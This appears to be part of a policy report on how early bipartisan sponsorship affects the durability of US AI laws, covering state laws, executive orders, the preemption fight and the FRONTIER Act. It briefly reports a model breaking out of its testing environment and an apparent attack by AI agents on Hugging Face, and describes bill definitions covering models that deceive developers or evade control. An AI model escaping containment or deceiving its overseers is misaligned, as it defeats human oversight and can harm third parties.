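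Jacobson and her coauthors traced four sets of bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and identified four things that can trigger partisanship.

The first is how sponsors define the problem. In 2019, Idaho Republican Greg Chaney sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed that bias was a real problem. Chaney dropped the requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The bill then passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously. The bail industry, which stood to lose business to the software, had helped draft the bill.

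The second is the policy tool. Both parties in Illinois supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

The third is who takes part. In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of algorithms. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for exemptions, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. Six academics testified for a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and Republicans split their votes.

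The last is the existing policy area to which legislators attach an issue. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it out of the parties' usual argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a more favorable policy area "subsystem shopping".

These cases cannot show how much each trigger matters, because several were often present at once. The insurance bill, for instance, involved both a dispute about race and organized industry opposition. The study also covered only bills that passed, so it cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing.

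Rodriguez's 2024 Colorado bill had all four triggers. It defined the problem as discrimination, imposed formal duties, set business against consumer advocates, and fell under consumer protection and civil rights, where the parties already disagreed. The House vote was largely partisan, as the study would predict, but the Senate vote was less so. The 2026 bill focused on notice and human review instead, much as Chaney had turned from bias to transparency, and passed the two chambers by a combined vote of 91 to 7.

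The triggers fit these votes fairly well, but they do not explain the law's failure, since the party behind it was also mainly responsible for replacing it. They also give reason to doubt that the 2026 vote settled anything. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party supports a light rule as a first step and the other supports it to prevent a stronger one. Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat who voted for the replacement, has already promised to return with a stronger bill and wants individuals to be able to sue.

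### Texas, California, New York and Illinois

Texas made its main concessions before passing a law. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, first proposed a bill that resembled Colorado's, with broad duties for high-risk systems. After businesses objected, he replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which forbids developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against people. The House passed it 146–3 that April. Because the discrimination rule requires intent, most companies need to do little except avoid conduct that few would defend. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it has not yet had a regular session in which to weaken the law since it took effect.

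The other three laws cover frontier developers. California's SB 53 was the second attempt at such a law by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. SB 53 left out that requirement and instead makes developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

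Wide majorities in the legislature did not prevent later changes to New York's RAISE Act. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the bill, and in June 2025 it passed the Senate 58–1, with most Republicans in favor, and the Assembly 119–22. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, negotiated changes before signing it in December, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law's main duty resembles California's, but large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

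Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Democrats controlled the state's legislature and governorship when it was signed.

| Law | Party in control | Main duty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
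| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Democrats | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Replaced before it took effect |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Republicans | Do not develop or use AI for listed harmful purposes | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Democrats | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Democrats | Publish a safety plan and report incidents quickly | Narrowed at signing; starts January 2027 |
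| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Democrats | Publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |

A federal law could still displace any of these state laws. Among the states, how much a law requires seems to matter more than its sponsors' party. CSIS found that the strictest proposals on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practice had become law. Companies that already publish safety plans have little reason to spend money fighting a law that requires them. The Illinois audits are a better test because they impose a new cost on many developers. If Illinois drops or postpones the audits before 2028 while California keeps its publication duty, the sponsors' party will not explain the difference, since Democrats control both states.

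In each of the five states, one party held both chambers and the governor's office when the law passed, so none of the laws needed votes from the other party. A sponsor in such a state can also recruit an original cosponsor from the minority while making few concessions. Minority legislators can rarely pass bills of their own, so some will gladly join the majority's, and a sponsor who does not need their votes has little reason to offer them anything in return. This is consistent with Dobson's finding that cross-party cosponsors help less where the majority is very secure.

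These sponsors often most needed the approval of a governor from their own party. Newsom vetoed a Democratic AI bill, Lamont threatened to veto one, Hochul cut one back, and Polis asked for changes to one as he signed it. Having a Republican cosponsor would not have helped Rodriguez predict whether Polis would defend the law.

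## Federal AI policy, 2023 to 2025

The first federal reporting requirement for developers of advanced AI ended when a new president revoked the executive order that created it. This was a simpler process than the one that ended Colorado's AI Act.

### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable AI models that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held each model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and explain how they protected both. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

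Until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in less than 12 days.

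President Biden imposed the reporting duty in his 2023 AI executive order under the Defense Production Act, so he needed no new statute. That 1950 law gives presidents power over industry for national defense. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports regular, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, about a year after the reporting duty took effect.

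### What outlived it

Biden's policies for the government's own work survived better than the duty on companies. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officer positions he created, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Trump's budget office still requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact AI", in language that partly mirrors Biden's. According to CSIS, the 10^26 figure also survived as a model for thresholds in state bills.

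The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body within NIST, two days after Biden signed the order. In March 2025, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of them. In June, the department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its stated mission changed from advancing "the science of AI safety" to policies that "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

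CAISI nevertheless continued testing models. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under Biden, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, under Trump.

After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, in April 2026, the White House briefly considered making developers submit such models for review. The order that Trump signed in June only invites developers to give the government access 30 days before release, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

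The government can still learn a good deal about new models from companies that cooperate, but companies can now refuse to share their test results, which they could not lawfully do in 2024. The 2023 order therefore failed by the standard of whether its central duty stayed in force.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their main budget bill. Supporters argued that differing state rules would discourage investment and weaken the US in its competition with China. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, but exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the budget bill 215–214 on May 22.

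Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then said she had not known it contained the ban on state AI regulation. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that she told her followers the ban violated states' rights and that she would have voted no had she known about it. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

Republicans were using reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, and the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are not mainly about the budget from such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to pause their AI rules to receive a share of additional broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, but it gave states a second reason to object, because they could now lose rural broadband money as well as their laws.

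In a 2025 letter, 17 Republican governors praised the rest of the bill but asked congressional leaders to remove the ban. They cited laws in their states that the ban would suspend, including Arkansas's prohibition on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. Forty state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

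Marsha Blackburn had similar concerns. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and its governor had signed the letter. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes how she negotiated with Cruz and won a shorter, five-year ban with exemptions for certain state laws. Maria Cantwell said the compromise would still give technology companies a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation. Blackburn then abandoned it. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, quotes her as saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it stopped states from acting.

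Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats were united, so four Republican votes were enough to remove the ban. After Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz gave up and urged the Senate to remove it. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), he suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded names, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment she had offered with Cantwell. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

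The 99–1 vote is evidence that few senators wanted to go on record for a provision its own author had abandoned. It is much weaker evidence that almost nobody in the Senate wanted to override state AI laws, although it is often cited as proof of that. Republican senators such as Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno had defended the provision in June, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles technology, promised after the vote to keep working on preemption.

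Still, Republicans did split over the ban, depending on who stood to lose from it. It would have stopped Arkansas, California and Colorado alike from enforcing their laws, so Republican governors who defended their own states' AI laws also protected those of Democratic states. California officials had opposed the 2022 privacy bill for a similar reason. Few of the state laws needed a cosponsor from the other party to get this protection, because the ban threatened all of them at once.

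### The December 2025 order

Supporters of the ban next considered adding it to the annual defense bill, and the White House prepared an executive order. In a letter on November 26, Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and her cosigners opposed both plans. Trump signed the order in December.

The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules, or violates the First Amendment by requiring developers to disclose information. The order also outlines limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous, much as Cruz's version would have done with broadband money. The German Marshall Fund notes that the order makes an exception for child safety laws, which addresses part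 of Blackburn's complaint.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. The Constitution lets Congress displace state law, while a president acting alone has to persuade a judge that an existing federal law or constitutional rule already does so. Governor Hochul signed New York's law on frontier developers the same month, and Illinois added its audit requirement the following July. The Justice Department intervened against Colorado's act, but the state was already working on a replacement.

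In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would preempt state AI rules, so the administration evidently did not regard its order as a substitute for legislation. The order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was. The presidency has not changed hands since it was issued, so its survival so far is very weak evidence of its durability.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz had much more success with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he sponsored with Amy Klobuchar. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires websites to remove them. Cruz first introduced the bill in 2024, but Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, held it up that year because he thought its language was vague and its criminal penalties too broad. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a highly critical post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that victims'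 families pressured Booker and that he settled for a few modest changes. Klobuchar's sponsorship had not satisfied every Democrat, but the sponsors had to concede little to resolve the remaining objections.

The revised Take It Down Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent in February 2025 and the House 409–2 in April. More than 100 organizations endorsed it, including Microsoft, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president signed it on May 19, 2025.

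The criminal provisions applied immediately, with prison terms of up to two years for publishing images of adults and three years for images of minors. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host user material, and sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, but not email or broadband providers. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the person in the image, or a representative, sends a signed notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it appeared without consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

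The FTC has enforced this duty since May 19, 2026. On May 11 it reminded at least 15 large companies of the deadline, and on May 19 it opened a website for complaints (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). On May 20 it warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes that they appeared to be breaking the law by offering victims no way to request removal. The letters made no formal finding against any company. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. In September the agency was still telling victims how to report platforms that ignored them (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

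Prosecutors have gone further under the criminal provisions. In April 2026, a man pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made images, the first conviction under the act, according to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). NCOSE is an advocacy group that had lobbied for the law. The government then seized two websites that had published hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

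A court challenge is probably the main threat to the removal duty. Platforms have a reason to remove anything doubtful, because they risk a fine for leaving up an unlawful image but are not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. The act gives the person who posted an image no way to contest its removal. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws against free-speech challenges, but those laws had no removal duty. A platform could also argue that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, still protects it. A court could even conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, because the removal provisions mention only intimate images while the criminal provisions separately name "digital forgeries". But the act's definitions suggest that the removal duty covers deepfakes too.

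The removal duty does not appear to have faced such a challenge yet. xAI filed a First Amendment suit in July 2026, but against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology (Masnick, 2026, *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*). The fate of the 1998 ban on showing minors harmful material suggests that sponsorship from both parties would do little to help the federal act in court.

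### Form, subject and sponsors

| Action | Legal form | Initial backing | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Executive order | Democratic president | Mainly AI safety and security | Revoked after 15 months |
| Ban on state AI laws | Provision in a budget bill | Republicans | State regulation of AI | Removed before the bill passed |
| December 2025 order | Executive order | Republican president | State regulation of AI | Not yet tested by a new president |
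| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Statute | Sponsors from both parties | Intimate images | In force and enforced |

The first and last rows fit the idea that early cross-party sponsorship makes regulation more durable, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act's legal form or its subject could each explain the difference on its own. The Act is the only statute of the four, and it deals with conduct that almost nobody defends. Trump could not have revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day if Democrats had passed it as a statute, even without a single Republican sponsor. He could have revoked a Biden order requiring platforms to remove deepfake nudes, but he would have had little reason to.

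Biden's order led to both the reporting duty for AI developers and the screening framework for synthetic DNA, so comparing the two holds the legal form constant. The Trump administration replaced the screening framework with a stricter one but has only asked AI developers to cooperate. Sponsorship cannot explain this difference, because neither measure had sponsors. More likely reasons are that the screening rules bind researchers who take federal money, that some DNA suppliers wanted them, and that the administration saw mandatory rules for AI developers as an obstacle to competing with China.

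Congress has yet to pass any statute on frontier AI risk, so there is no pair of laws on that subject to compare.

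## Federal bills on the most capable AI models, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, members of both parties have worked together on several bills that would regulate developers of the most capable AI models. None had become law by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge their durability. Each side made concessions to get the other's support, and the November 2026 elections strained one of these bargains before Congress had voted on it.

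### Testing before release

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who also sponsors KOSA, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, which had only required companies to report the results of their own tests. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

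The bill would leave state AI laws in place. Hawley had opposed the 2025 attempt to ban them, so Blumenthal did not have to offer preemption to get a Republican partner. But the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had written the Senate version of that ban. Hawley and Blumenthal pushed for a vote in September 2026, a year after introducing the bill, but it has not become law.

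If Congress did pass the bill, the testing program would end after seven years unless renewed. Opponents could end it just by delaying the renewal, as Rand Paul did with the chemical security program.

### The June draft

According to LawAI, a legal research group, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to an AI bill that would preempt state laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan. Trahan wrote that she decided to support the bill after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's cybersecurity capabilities.

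The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, was released on June 4, 2026. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and obtain a third-party audit, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* interprets the audits and the short time limit as an attempt to make preemption politically workable after the Senate voted 99–1 against a longer ban on state regulation.

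The preemption covered much more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, signed on to the draft. That made three members from each party, but the parties themselves had not agreed on it. The House Democratic Commission on AI, a panel preparing policies for a possible Democratic majority, opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as split between members who wanted to compromise and members who wanted sweeping regulation.

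The Washington Examiner reports that industry, labor and civil society groups also objected. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Mollenkamp. The White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Zweifel-Keegan points out that neither Obernolte nor Trahan had a leadership role on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. The sponsors of the 2024 privacy draft chaired the relevant committees in both chambers but could not win their parties' support. Obernolte and Trahan started with less authority and had to persuade a more divided audience.

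### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It dropped the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and sorts developers into three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the thresholds and duties. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

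| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
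| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would amount to murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a planned test and shows that catastrophic risk has increased.

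The outside bodies, called independent verification organizations, would check whether a company had followed its own plan and judge whether its precautions were good enough. They could see unredacted records at any time. An organization that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

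These powers go well beyond a duty to publish a plan, and three Republicans sponsored them. That is some evidence against the view that seeking Republican cosponsors always weakens a bill. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could still report an incident to the government, since the bill lets any member of the public do so, but nothing in it would stop their employer from firing them for it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar complaint and also objected to the remaining preemption.

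Other critics came to support the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, had been concerned about the June draft but called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement that Trahan's office published and Capitol Releases archived. She still wanted changes. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Peters said he had supported the draft so that it could be developed into a better bill, and that outside experts had helped with that work. Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but wanted something that this Congress could pass and the president would sign.

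### Preemption as the price of Republican support

In a little over a year, supporters of preemption asked for progressively less of it and offered more federal regulation in return.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties on developers in return |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most regulation of AI, for ten years | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Regulation of AI development, for three years | Safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection |
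| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing, verification and incident reporting | Safety plans, audits, outside verification, emergency orders |

The July version preserves state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, as well as rules for businesses that use AI. That answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would apparently also preserve California's law on training data.

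AI safety groups gained less from the narrowing, because the bill would still displace the state laws they care about most. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. On paper, the federal duties are at least as strong as the states' in several respects. The bill would require yearly audits, as Illinois does. Its fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. It would also require continuous outside verification of developers, which no state does. But states could no longer go further, even if Congress then left the law unchanged for twenty years, as it has with COPPA's age limit.

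Support for preemption also crosses party lines. Peters, a California Democrat, listed the bill's uniform national standards among its merits, and Hawley's bill shows that some Republicans will sponsor strict rules without preemption. Preemption is best described as a condition for support from the White House and the Republicans who control the relevant committees, and even they may want more. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

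Preemption might make a federal law last longer, much as the liability cap seems to have helped the Price–Anderson Act's insurance requirement survive. Repealing the FRONTIER Act would bring the preempted state laws back into force, which would give developers a reason to oppose repeal. They could still lobby Congress to weaken the duties and keep the preemption, so the duties would be best protected if they and the preemption could only end together.

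The preemption in the June draft would have expired after three years, which gave supporters of regulation a different safeguard. Companies would have had to ask Congress to extend it, and Democrats could have demanded something in exchange. The summary of the July bill gives no end date, so the sponsors may have narrowed the preemption but made it permanent.

### What a later administration could change

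The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the detail to a new under secretary of commerce, whom the secretary would appoint. That official would write the minimum requirements for safety plans and license the verification organizations. The bill gives 180 days for these rules, but agencies often miss such deadlines. Very large developers would have no licensed organization to hire until the official approved one, and states could not set their own verification rules in the meantime.

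The verification standard is also loose. Precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An administration that expected enormous economic benefits from AI could therefore accept substantial risk, and its successor could reach the opposite conclusion without a change to the statute.

The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would release some companies from their duties, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

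One provision would reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and enforce the main duties themselves. Even if an administration lost interest in the law, the attorney general of California or New York could still sue a developer that had published no safety plan. This provision may do more for the law's durability than another Republican cosponsor would, because a president cannot dismiss state attorneys general.

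### September's push in the House

In her statement at the bill's introduction, Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was apparently referring to an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and hoped for a committee markup in September.

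On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders, calling the recent incidents "warning shots" and asking for urgent action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan signed, as did Ted Lieu, a California Democrat on his party's AI commission. Lieu's signature suggests that the incidents had narrowed the gap between the two Democratic camps, at least on the need for a law.

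The letter said that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills. If so, members of both parties had little trouble working together, but their bills lacked a place on the House schedule. H.R. 9925 had not even been reported. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of early September.

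### The Senate talks

The Senate negotiators had the authority that Obernolte and Trahan lacked. Cruz chaired the committee, John Thune of South Dakota controlled the floor as majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar was an experienced Democratic partner. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that congressional sources considered their bill the only one with a chance before 2027. On September 10 it seemed they might introduce it within a week.

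The talks covered three difficult issues: a duty of care for developers, a power to block models, and how far a federal law should displace state ones. House Republicans had already rejected a duty of care for social media companies in KOSA. Cruz also wanted the AI bill to address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower purpose than that of the FRONTIER Act, which also covers cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

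*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns that same week. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed government certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. By contrast, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to act before it adjourned rather than wait for a perfect policy.

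By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he was frustrated by the delay. Cruz also objected to a separate Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board. By early December Congress had enacted no bill from the talks.

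Cruz and Klobuchar had also sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law less than a year after they introduced it. They could not agree on a frontier AI bill to introduce before the election. They had more time for the first bill, and the first lady campaigned for it, but the most obvious difference is the subject. Almost nobody defends fake nudes of real people, while a power to block new models could cost the largest AI companies billions of dollars, and preemption divides both parties.

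### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of what her office called "her updated" FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The July bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its supporters would have had to reintroduce it in 2027 regardless of the election result.

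The timing suggests that Trahan was adapting the bill to a House that her party will control, but the election may not be the reason for the changes. Subramanyam had asked for new language on containment in August, and several of the groups that praised the July bill had wanted further revisions. The sponsors had already rewritten the bill once, in June and July, when Republicans held both chambers. All six remained sponsors, even though Obernolte had to accept much narrower preemption than he first sought. Their continued support is the best evidence so far that the agreement can survive a change in its terms.

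The bargain has not yet survived a change in power. It will have held if Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin sponsor the version introduced in 2027 and that version still displaces some state laws. If Trahan introduces it with only Democrats, or with Republicans who have asked for different things, the early agreement will mainly have provided a first draft of the bill.

Sponsors handled two earlier bills differently after the House changed hands. When Democrats won the House in 2006, Louise Slaughter kept the text of the genetic discrimination bill, which the Senate had already passed 98–0, and the House soon passed it. Cathy McMorris Rodgers became a committee chair after Republicans won the House in 2022, but she returned with a different privacy bill and a different Democratic partner. Neither chamber had voted on the earlier privacy bill. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that bill, since it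 has not had a floor vote either and the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft it came from.

Republicans also keep much of their bargaining power. Senate Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end a filibuster, and would need at least eleven to override a Trump veto. Obernolte's sponsorship of a House bill does not supply any of those votes. Republicans do lose control of the schedule. Cantwell will probably replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and a Democrat will replace Thune as majority leader, so two of the three senators in the September talks will no longer decide which bills move.

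Trahan's bill will also have competition within her own party. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, two of the Democrats who signed the September letter, have outlined a SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. If they introduce it together, it will have early cross-party sponsorship too, and a coalition could not choose between the two bills by looking only at the sponsors' parties.

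Democrats will soon have more to lose from federal preemption, because New York's law on frontier developers and most provisions of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Each state law that takes effect will probably make the dispute over preemption harder to settle, as happened with privacy.

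## How well early sponsorship sorts the cases

The AI laws and bills are too new to show whether early sponsors from both parties make a law last, but ten older laws allow a rough comparison. Ragusa finds in *Undoing Past Policies* that Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it, and much less likely afterwards. The table therefore scores only laws that Congress passed at least ten years ago. It counts years from enactment.

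| Case | Early sponsors from both parties | Enacted | Years in force | Central duty still working | Cause of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act (1946) | No | Yes | 8 | No | Technology and industry's interests changed |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | No | Yes | 72 | Yes | |
| Price–Anderson Act (1957) | No | Yes | 69, with lapses for new reactors | Yes | |
| Dickey–Wicker rider (1996) | No | Yes | 30 | Yes | |
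| COPPA (1998) | Yes | Yes | 28 | Yes | |
| Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Unclear | Yes | 0 | No | Courts blocked it |
| Rider on patents for human organisms (2004) | No | Yes | 22 | Yes | |
| Chemical plant security (2006) | Yes, at its last renewal | Yes | Almost 17 | No | Sunset |
| GINA (2008) | Yes | Yes | 18 | Yes | |
| Cyber information-sharing law (2015) | Yes | Yes | Almost 11, with two lapses | Yes, on short extensions | |
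| ADVANCE Act (2024) | Yes | Yes | 2 | Too recent to score | |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | No | Yes | 0 | Too recent to score | |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Yes | Yes | 1 | Too recent to score | |
| AI laws in Texas, California, New York and Illinois (2025–26) | Not coded | Yes | 1 or less | Too recent to score | |
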